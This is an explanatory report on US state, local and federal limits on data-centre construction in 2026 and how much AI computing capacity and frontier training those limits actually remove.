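# Effects of data-centre limits on AI services and frontier training

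## What data centres do for AI and how new ones are limited

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that the United States had more than 3,000 in operation in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. Data centres have existed for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) has caused the recent surge in building, and resistance has grown with the surge. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, from August 2026, cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. In the midterm elections that November, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions also chose to ban or restrict them.

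### Inside an AI data centre

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The computing power of these chips is called AI compute, or just compute. The chips have to exchange data very quickly, so operators pack them close together in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. Some chillers evaporate water and others reuse most of it, so two sites of the same size can take quite different amounts from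 the local supply. Diesel generators provide backup power during power cuts.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest sites, covers 875 acres. It will cost about $32 billion to build and equip, and will use about as much electricity on average as the city of Seattle.

People in the industry state a data centre's size as its electric power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). They do this partly because companies rarely publish their chip counts, whereas power capacity appears in permits and analysts can estimate it from satellite images of the cooling equipment. Power is also what developers have most trouble getting, and it largely determines where they build. A megawatt figure in a rule can refer to "IT power", which covers only the computing equipment, or "facility power", which also includes cooling and everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the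 Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, so a site with 100 MW of facility power has about 77 MW for its computers.

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million), or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. This assumes that OpenAI's figure refers to IT power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the result would be up to 30% lower if the figure referred to facility power. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of capacity that opens in 2027 will provide more computing power than a gigawatt did in 2025. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of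 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled.

### What the compute is for

In training, a model learns patterns from a large body of data. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or carry out tasks. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model, one at or near the best existing capability, takes around 10^26 calculations, and that a single chatbot reply takes around 10^14. On those figures, one training run takes as many calculations as a trillion replies, or a thousand replies to each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users.

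Sorting the uses of compute by purpose shows more clearly who loses when it runs short. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute served customers. The other half was research compute, meaning all the compute used to develop models. Developing a model involves much more than the single enormous training run that people often imagine. In 2024, final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before a final run: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material written by models), tests of ideas that may not work, and whole models that are never released.

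AI companies also use data centres for internal deployment, which means running their own models, including unreleased ones, for their own work. Much of this now runs through agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its Codex agent in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Over the same period, median use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

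These newer practices make the line between training and inference hard to draw. In reinforcement learning, which companies use to teach models to reason through difficult problems, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and an update makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The model then has to write new attempts, because the old ones came from the version before the update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this repeated writing as extra work that earlier stages of training, which use fixed data, do not require. It can take most of the computing resources, and *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at 70% when attempts run to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because writing attempts is inference, a cluster of chips in the middle of a training run may spend most of its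 computing resources on the same kind of work that it would do for a customer.

Research agents also blur the line between training and inference. When a researcher has an agent write code and run an experiment, the chips are running a finished model, which is inference, but the result goes into the next model. A figure for "inference" therefore does not show how much compute reaches the public, because it includes research and other internal uses, such as work for the legal department.

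### From land to working chips

A new site goes through several steps before its chips can run, and developers often pursue more than one at a time. One step is acquiring land, and the buyer is often not the AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The cloud provider may not own the buildings either. Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* describes the typical deal for an independent developer, who buys the land through a special-purpose company, finances the construction and leases the completed site to a tenant. A limit on data centres therefore tends to affect a developer or cloud provider first and the AI lab later, when compute becomes scarcer or more expensive to rent.

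The land needs suitable zoning, the local rules on what owners may build where. According to Reed Smith's *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*, developers first check whether the local code, which commonly classes data centres as industrial, allows them on the plot. Siting limits, which restrict where data centres may stand, act through these local rules. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, part of a toolkit for campaigners, covers local bans, required setbacks and minimum distances. A developer blocked by a siting limit can still try the next county, and the AI Now Institute warns that city and county moratoriums may push projects into neighbouring areas with weaker protections.

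Moving a data centre elsewhere makes little difference to its eventual users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply. Chatbots and training runs don't need computers nearby, though a few applications, such as driverless cars, may.

Power is usually harder to get than land. The developer contracts with a utility or an independent producer for electricity and a grid connection, but connections take so long that many companies generate their own electricity on site, typically from natural gas. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power. The Abilene campus, for instance, was designed to start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid later.

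A capacity limit is a rule on how much data-centre power anyone may build or connect. It can restrict the power supply directly, as a halt to new grid connections does, or it can restrict permits for data centres above a certain size, as New York's pause on state environmental permits does for those of 50 MW or more. A developer with its own gas turbines might get round a halt on connections but would still need the environmental permit. On-site generation also brings permit problems. US law puts heavy requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and a gigawatt-scale set of diesel generators could reach that in a few hours, which is one reason diesel remains a backup.

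Construction follows the permits, and the chips are installed last. Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of a roof and the start of operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if cooling or power is late. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A refusal at the zoning stage therefore removes compute that would have arrived a year or two later. It does not affect sites already under construction, and the buyer can still install the chips elsewhere if another building has spare power.

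Either kind of limit can be a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to new permits, construction or grid connections. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that a local government generally has to set a clear end date, often no more than a year away, and use the time to study the effects or finish new rules. A capacity limit in a single state works much like a siting limit for a company that can build anywhere in the country, because other states remain open.

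### Why people want limits, and why others oppose them

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The following month, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half cited resource use, with water and energy at 18% each, and 16% cited pollution, including noise. About a fifth cited the quality of local life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other purposes, and a similar share cited economic harm, such as higher utility bills. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 14% told Gallup they disliked or distrusted AI and 12% feared it would replace workers.

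Local complaints are also the ones that have been growing. Between January and August 2026, the share of adults who called data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who called them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50% (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). Over roughly the same period, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. People seem to have turned against data centres this year more because of the buildings than because of AI.

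Some of the complaints are better founded than others. Ostrovsky finds mixed evidence on electricity bills. States with many data centres, including Virginia, often saw smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states jumped 76% in the year to early 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres, while some industry observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. US data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, roughly one two-thousandth of what agriculture used, but that national comparison doesn't rule out shortages in dry counties. The evidence on air pollution is more concrete, at least in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighbourhoods near a data centre after Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines there.

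Some advocates of limits are concerned about AI itself. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports worries that technology companies are gaining too much power over human affairs, and describes data centres as the physical form in which people encounter those companies. It also covers a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause large AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI safety and prosperity. Moving a data centre to the next county solves the problem for a neighbour who objects to the noise, but does nothing for people who fear what more advanced AI could do.

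Supporters of data centres most often cite jobs, which 55% of them gave to Gallup as their reason for wanting one nearby; 13% mentioned tax revenue. Opponents also cite jobs, but they mean work lost to AI. In Congress, the main objection to limits is that a slowdown would hand China the lead in AI. Brookings adds that broad, long-term bans could damage the digital economy, and that slower construction will not stop the demand for computing. *Pausing Progress?*, in the engineering trade magazine *Engineering Inc.*, accepts that a pause gives officials time to study the effects on grids and water, but warns that moratoriums can drag on, drive developers to abandon projects, or let politicians avoid a decision.

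Much of the argument over data-centre limits is about the places where the centres stand, but a limit's effect on AI depends on the shortfall, which is the compute missing at a given date compared with what would have existed without the limit. A company with a shortfall has to ration or reprice the services people use, scale back the research that leads to new frontier models, or do both. Largely the same chips can do both kinds of work, so a zoning code or grid rule does not determine which the company cuts, and it has a good deal of freedom to choose.

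## What a data-centre rule stops, and for how long

Newspapers use the word "moratorium" for measures that have little in common. In 2026 it could mean a six-month pause in an Alabama town where nobody had proposed a data centre, or a bill in Congress to halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide until lawmakers passed AI legislation. Georgetown Climate Center sorts moratoriums into three types by their goals and characteristics. To work out what a rule does to AI, though, it is more useful to read its terms, and six questions cover most of them:

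1. How large does a data centre have to be before the rule applies?
2. Which step does the rule halt: zoning, an environmental permit, the grid connection or construction itself?
3. What happens to projects that already have permits or are under construction?
4. Does the rule cover expansions of existing sites, and the replacement of old chips with new ones?
5. How long does it last?
6. What has to happen for it to end?

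A company can add compute in a building whose power supply is frozen if it can still replace its chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. A pause that officials expect to last a year may also run longer if its legal end depends on a study with no deadline, as New York's does.

### New York's permit pause

New York became the first state with a statewide data-centre moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order pauses discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for any data centre capable of using 50 MW or more. If that figure means facility power, a site at the threshold has about 38 MW for its computers, enough for roughly 35,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power. The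 gigawatt-scale campuses used to train frontier models are far above the threshold, but a developer can still apply to build a 49 MW site.

The order halts only one kind of permit. A project that needs only local zoning and building permits can go ahead whatever its size. A project can also go ahead if the department had deemed its state application complete by 14 July, but a similar project with a missing document has to wait. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research are exempt. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists some of the research that qualifies: certain university facilities, quantum computing, biomedical work and Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions. MeriTalk also reports that the pause covers expansions. An operator can still replace the chips in an existing building,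 however, if the work needs no new state permit.

The "up to one year" in MeriTalk's headline is a forecast. Hochul has spoken of about a year, but Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline in the order. The pause runs until another state agency, the Department of Public Service, completes an environmental impact statement on the whole industry. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* gives the same reading of the end date. The review includes a public hearing, and the pause will last longer if the review runs late.

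On 4 June the state legislature passed a rival measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes it as a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Hochul had not signed it by August, and Hodgson Russ expected her to veto it before the end of the year. Until she does, a developer who sizes a project at 45 MW to stay under the order risks falling under the act. Some of the act's provisions would outlast its moratorium. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* says that anyone who builds a large data centre, or adds 20 MW or more to an existing one, would have to fund a benefits programme for the host community.

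### Texas, Oregon and Maine

A pause that depends on one official can end quickly, as it did in Texas. By early August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In September, during his re-election campaign, he also announced a moratorium on project approvals. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, recounts what followed. An automated state system kept issuing construction permits for another month. Officials then suspended the permits that 17 data centres had received this way, pending an investigation by the state's grid operator, ERCOT. Abbott lost the election, and in November his office directed the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to start issuing permits again. The directive reportedly declared ERCOT's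 investigation complete, but what ERCOT found is unclear.

The pause on approvals lasted about two months, which is short compared with the year or two a large site takes to build. One of the first projects permitted afterwards was a $24 billion SpaceX data centre in the Rio Grande valley, with 35 gas turbines of its own to supply about 750 MW.

Texas has no statewide pause on approvals, but it may soon have one. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature can meet and pass protections. The legislature's next regular session also begins in January, so her pause could be brief or could lead straight into permanent rules. Developers know roughly when the pause would start, so they have a reason to file early, and the months of notice may bring some approvals forward.

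In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek banned data-centre projects involving state land, then in October 2026 asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium. The land ban only limits where developers can build, so they can avoid it by buying private land. The permit pause also applies on private land, at least to projects that need one of the regulator's permits.

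Maine nearly acted before New York, Texas or Oregon. Its legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, as Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) recounts, but the governor vetoed it and it never took effect. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, and in October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. But governors imposed all the pauses that began in New York, Texas and Oregon. A governor can impose a pause in a day without settling the details that hold up a bill, and can usually lift it just as fast. Developers and AI companies planning several years ahead should probably treat these pauses as less durable than a statute with the same terms.

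### County and city moratoriums

Most of the rules in force are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. A typical local moratorium halts new construction or local approvals for a fixed period while officials write new rules. On 30 June, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause that will expire at the end of 2027 unless the county changes it. The one-year moratorium in Superior, Wisconsin, runs to June 2027, and the six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, runs to February.

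Data Center Watch's September briefing notes that many local governments now act before anyone has applied to build. Harpersville had received no proposal, although developers had approached its neighbours. Superior acted after Google proposed a $2 billion site across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. A pause like this removes no compute when it passes, because there is no project to stop. Its later effect depends on the standards officials write during the pause, which may be mild or may make building impractical.

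Some local restrictions last much longer than a typical pause. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium through 2031, which it adopted because of its limited water supply and without a specific project in mind. In that time, developers could plan, build and fill several generations of data centres elsewhere. By September, a county in Kentucky had permanently banned data-centre construction.

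### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

A local or state rule leaves developers free to build elsewhere in the country, which is the core of the case for federal action. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes this as a collective action problem. When a data centre connects to the grid in one town, electricity bills can rise across the utility's whole region, including for people with no vote in that town. Blocking a project locally does not always protect residents either. Around Memphis, a developer moved a project across the state line after local opposition, and it still affected the same people's air and water. AI Now therefore wants a temporary national halt, during which states, local governments and utility regulators could write lasting protections. It also wants the law to state that federal rules do not override stricter local ones.

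AI Now cites the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as a strong example, though the bill, unlike this proposal, has no time limit. It also has a broader purpose. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Sanders, 2026) says the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", which is not the main aim of any of the state pauses.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, counts a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". This test has no power threshold, and the bill does not define "at scale". The second covers a site whose capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and whose design allows either liquid cooling of the hardware or at least 20 kW to a single server rack. Connected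 or adjacent sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus into 19 MW pieces.

From the day of enactment, work on these sites could not "commence or proceed", even if a project had permits or a building was half finished. The halt covers upgrades to existing AI data centres as well as new construction. Because the definition includes equipment such as server racks, replacing old racks with more powerful ones would probably count as an upgrade, though existing chips could keep running. The bill is much stricter than New York's order, which lets an operator modernise a building and lets many projects already in progress continue.

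To end the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet a long list of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- The economic gains benefit workers, through measures that include policies to prevent job displacement and to share AI companies' wealth with the public.
- New or upgraded AI data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and they create union jobs.
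- Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre, and governments do not subsidise it.

Even then, the halt would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it. The conditions would carry political weight, but a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. How long it lasted would depend on whether the bill's supporters could keep a majority from lifting it.

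The bill also tries to stop data-centre construction from moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports to any country without comparable laws of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI models at scale. To be comparable, a country's laws would have to meet the same list of conditions, including those on labour and the environment, and few if any countries would qualify on the first day. Together with the ban on upgrades, the export ban would leave very few places where a company could legally install a large shipment of new AI chips that fell under US export rules. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that the provision would use up American leverage over chips by pushing domestic labour and environmental priorities on unwilling partners.

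Purser also objects that the definition of an AI data centre is too broad. Data centres also run video streaming, shopping and online banking, and AI made up only about a quarter of their workloads in 2025. The definition's thresholds, 20 MW sites with 20-kilowatt racks, include ordinary cloud and business facilities, so the moratorium would stop far more than AI data centres.

The bill's text supports this objection, and the bill is wider than Purser describes. Her summary of the first test mentions developing models but leaves out operating them, and including operation extends the test to sites that only serve customers. Her summary of the second test leaves out liquid cooling, which is an alternative to the rack test and so extends the ban to more sites. A building with only ordinary racks, which draw about 10 kilowatts each, might fall outside the ban. But the bill refers to power for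 "a single server rack", so read literally, a few dense racks could bring a whole 20 MW cloud site within it.

A broad definition has practical advantages, although it would still burden ordinary cloud services. An inspector can check a building's power supply and cooling without knowing what software is running inside, whereas a definition based only on use would depend on what companies told the government. Under that definition, an operator could also build a general cloud site during the halt and fill it with AI chips later. Congress could narrow the equipment test, for instance by raising the rack threshold towards the 100 kilowatts or more that a current AI rack draws, but a developer might then spread the same chips over more racks.

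The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent its version to the Commerce Committee on 25 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since its referral to committee. On the day of the launch, Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Unless they pass first, both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

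Support for a moratorium may continue even if the bill fails. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he would consider pushing for one if lawmakers cannot agree on federal guardrails. Other Democrats disagree, including Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who argues in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that a moratorium would send data centres to the communities least able to resist them. His objection applies better to state and local bans than to a nationwide ban, because a nationwide ban would cover every American community.

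### Making data centres pay for the grid

Heinrich prefers to let data centres connect to the grid and make them pay for it. States already do this through large-load tariffs, in which a utility sets separate prices and terms for customers that use very large amounts of electricity. These tariffs can require customers to pay for the grid upgrades they cause, or to provide financial guarantees in case they use less power than they asked for. By October 2025, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon had passed laws requiring their regulators to create such tariffs, according to a survey by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). Oregon's governor still asked for a permit pause a year later, so tariffs evidently do not settle every complaint.

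Federal officials were slower to get involved. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, unanimously declined to take over the connection of large users from the states. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports that FERC did acknowledge that existing tariffs had fallen behind the demands of data centres. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which according to BTW Media would require state regulators to consider a new cost standard for data centres with a peak demand of at least 100 MW. Regulators could still decline to adopt the standard after considering it. In September Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill on data centres' energy costs because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed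 data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

Congress then passed a broader law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades needed to serve them (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates. The law also applies to cryptocurrency mines and gives FERC 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). Data centres will therefore not face the charges immediately, and the size of the charges will depend on how FERC assigns the costs.

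Heinrich's office expects data centres to pay about $55 billion towards transmission over the next decade, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. That is a large sum for household electricity customers but modest for the AI industry. The whole industry would pay the extra $35 billion over ten years, and OpenAI's Abilene campus alone costs roughly that much. A local tariff can add charges for nearby lines or power plants, which could rule out a project with thin margins. But costs of this size seem unlikely to stop a frontier lab from building.

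The same law could well increase the supply of compute. It shortens permitting timelines for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits litigation. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes it as "very much a data center bill", because power is the biggest obstacle to getting AI sites running. Many environmental groups opposed it, partly because it also eases the way for oil and gas pipelines and gas-fired power plants. Edwards reports that the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation also objected to its limits on judicial review and its changes to environmental law. The law's main effect on AI may be to speed up data-centre development, even though its cost provisions, read alone, look like a restriction.

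### Training and inference under the same rule

None of these measures treats a site for training models differently from one for inference. New York's order applies to any large data centre outside its exemptions. The Ratepayer Protection Act covers sites that use electricity mainly for computing, data storage and other IT. The federal moratorium bill explicitly covers both the development and the operation of models. New York exempts some research, but the research on MeriTalk's list is academic or in particular scientific fields, so a commercial lab's new training campus would not obviously qualify.

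The rules therefore affect activities their supporters may not have had in mind. A county trying to protect its water may delay a site where a lab wanted to train its next model. A federal bill meant to slow frontier AI would also stop companies from expanding the sites they use to answer customers' questions.

If a state banned new training sites but allowed new inference sites, a company could still expand training by moving its customer work to a new site and using the chips this freed elsewhere. The ban would still limit training if the older sites were too small or too poorly connected for a large run, but much of the research that leads to a new model doesn't need one enormous cluster. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so an inspector monitoring the chips might not be able to tell a training run from a busy chatbot. To limit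 frontier training specifically, a government would need rules on how companies use their chips, wherever those chips are, and some way to check compliance.

Megawatts are much easier to check than compute, but they measure it imperfectly. OpenAI's growth in 2025 implies that each megawatt supported about a third more compute than a year earlier. If chips keep improving at that rate and the rule stays the same, a site just under New York's threshold will hold nearly twice as much compute after two years.

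## How much computing capacity a limit removes

To estimate what a limit removes, an analyst needs two dates for every project it affects: when the project would have opened without the limit, and when it will open now. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the projects in the area, with their power and likely opening dates.
2. Take out the ones the rule does not reach.
3. Estimate how long the rule delays each of the others, beyond any delay they would have had anyway.
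4. Subtract the capacity that companies build elsewhere, or squeeze out of existing sites, because of the limit.
5. Convert the remainder into compute at a chosen date.

In symbols, the shortfall at date *t* is

*S*(*t*) = *k*(*t*) × [*D*(*t*) − *R*(*t*)]

where *D* is the power capacity that would have been running by then but for the limit, *R* is the replacement capacity running by then, and *k* is the compute that each gigawatt supports.

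Suppose a county's one-year pause delays a 500 MW campus from January 2028 to January 2029. In June 2028, *D* is 0.5 GW. If the AI company that planned to rent the campus has leased an extra 300 MW in another state, *R* is 0.3 GW and the company is 0.2 GW short, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's 2025 ratio. The shortfall ends when the campus opens in January 2029. This calculation covers only one company. If a rival would otherwise have rented the 300 MW, the industry is still 0.5 GW short in June 2028, and the rival bears part of the loss.

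The early steps in estimating lost capacity can reduce a large figure to almost nothing. Maine's vetoed moratorium would have covered the whole state, but *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found that developers had less than 5 MW planned there. It also found four Indiana counties with moratoriums and no data centres, where any proposals were still at an early stage.

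Lawsuits can free a project from a rule too. Hill County, the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* also describes a North Carolina developer who planned a 750 MW data centre. The developer argues that an earlier zoning permit gave it a vested right to build, which a later moratorium cannot remove. If the court agrees, those 750 MW would be excluded at step 2.

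At step 3, it is easy to blame the rule for a delay that would have happened anyway. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and that was before most of the current moratoriums existed.

### SemiAnalysis's audit of local moratoriums

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, has worked through the first three steps for local moratoriums in the United States. In September 2026 it estimated that about 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions, and that only 1.5 GW faced delay. By October, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, more than 300 moratoriums covered areas with about 21 GW of projects, and about 2.3 GW, in three projects, was likely to be delayed.

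Roughly 11% of the capacity in those areas faced delay. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports a project-by-project review, which found that a moratorium usually did not cover the site or the permit, or did not overlap with the project's timeline. Most of the exposed projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the pause expired. For example, a moratorium that ends in 2027 does not delay a developer who needs a building permit in 2028.

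Tom's Hardware compares the 2.3 GW with 38 GW expected to come online in 2027. That 38 GW is almost certainly the forecast for new capacity in the whole United States, because Barkin and colleagues give 33.8 GW for the top 20 states alone. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 GW of global additions that year, a figure that *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) presents as if it were for the US alone. Fortune (2026) reports a separate 38 GW figure, which is Morgan Stanley's projection of the power shortfall for US data centres between 2026 and 2028.

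If all three delayed projects, totalling 2.3 GW, had been due in 2027, they would have made up 6% of that year's US additions. Their share of all running capacity would be smaller, because SemiAnalysis also expects the US to add 21 GW in 2026, and 2.3 GW is less than 4% of the two years' additions combined. The loss could still be significant for a single company, since OpenAI had only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At 2025's ratio of computing capacity to power, 2.3 GW would support about 2 million H100-equivalents, or perhaps 3.7 million at the efficiency chips may reach by the end of 2027.

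The audit's main omission is the permit pause in Texas, which SemiAnalysis left out of the 2.3 GW even though Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged pause the biggest risk to their forecast. They expect the country to add 62.2 GW in 2028, with close to 30% of that, or about 18 GW, in Texas.

That pause is over, but the governor-elect has promised another. A pause from mid-January until the legislature's regular session closes on 31 May would last four and a half months, and one that continued until new laws take effect in late summer would last about seven. If every Texas project due in 2028 were delayed by seven months, and their opening dates were spread evenly over the year, about 10.5 GW would slip into 2029, or 17% of the country's expected additions for 2028. The real loss should be well below that, since many projects will already have their permits or will not need one during the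 pause. But even a third of that 10.5 GW would exceed the effect of all the local moratoriums in the audit.

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 sites through property records, permits, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, which is much better evidence than press releases. However, the firm sells the model to technology companies and investors, and its articles on moratoriums also advertise it. Only subscribers get the project-level detail, so an outsider cannot easily check which three projects the firm counted as delayed in its audit, or why it cleared the others.

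Customers who invest based on a forecast want it to be accurate, which gives SemiAnalysis a reason to report delays as well as progress. It has done so for some large projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues also point out that their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months for the sites that the biggest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased ones. This is a weaker defence, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed that only about 25 GW would be built worldwide in 2027, when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW. If he is right, the 2.3 GW would be a larger share of the total.

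### Why the totals of blocked investment look larger

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, publishes much more dramatic numbers. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the following quarter. These totals and the audit can both be correct.

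Counts of stopped projects cover every kind of opposition. Relae, an organisation, counted 16 projects, worth $64 billion in total, that community pushback stopped in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of them, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. An audit of moratoriums would miss many of these projects.

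Data Center Watch also counts blocked and delayed projects in one total, so a $10 billion project can add the full $10 billion even if it is only a few months late. Many of the projects were also far from being built. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that cancellations are concentrated among announced projects that have neither ordered equipment nor signed a grid connection agreement. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 GW of large loads by April 2026, almost five times the state's record peak demand, and most of that load will never be built, whether or not anyone opposes it.

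Dollars are also a poor measure of computing capacity. The Abilene campus costs about $32 billion for a planned 1.2 GW, or $27 billion per gigawatt. Davis and Olson give the cost of Project Jupiter, an Oracle development in New Mexico for OpenAI's use, as $165 billion, and SemiAnalysis puts its computing equipment at 1.3 GW, which works out to about $127 billion per gigawatt. The difference probably reflects what each figure includes, such as chips or later phases. The $130 billion in the first-quarter total, which is less than the cost of Jupiter alone, would buy nearly 5 GW at Abilene's price per gigawatt but about 1 GW at Jupiter's.

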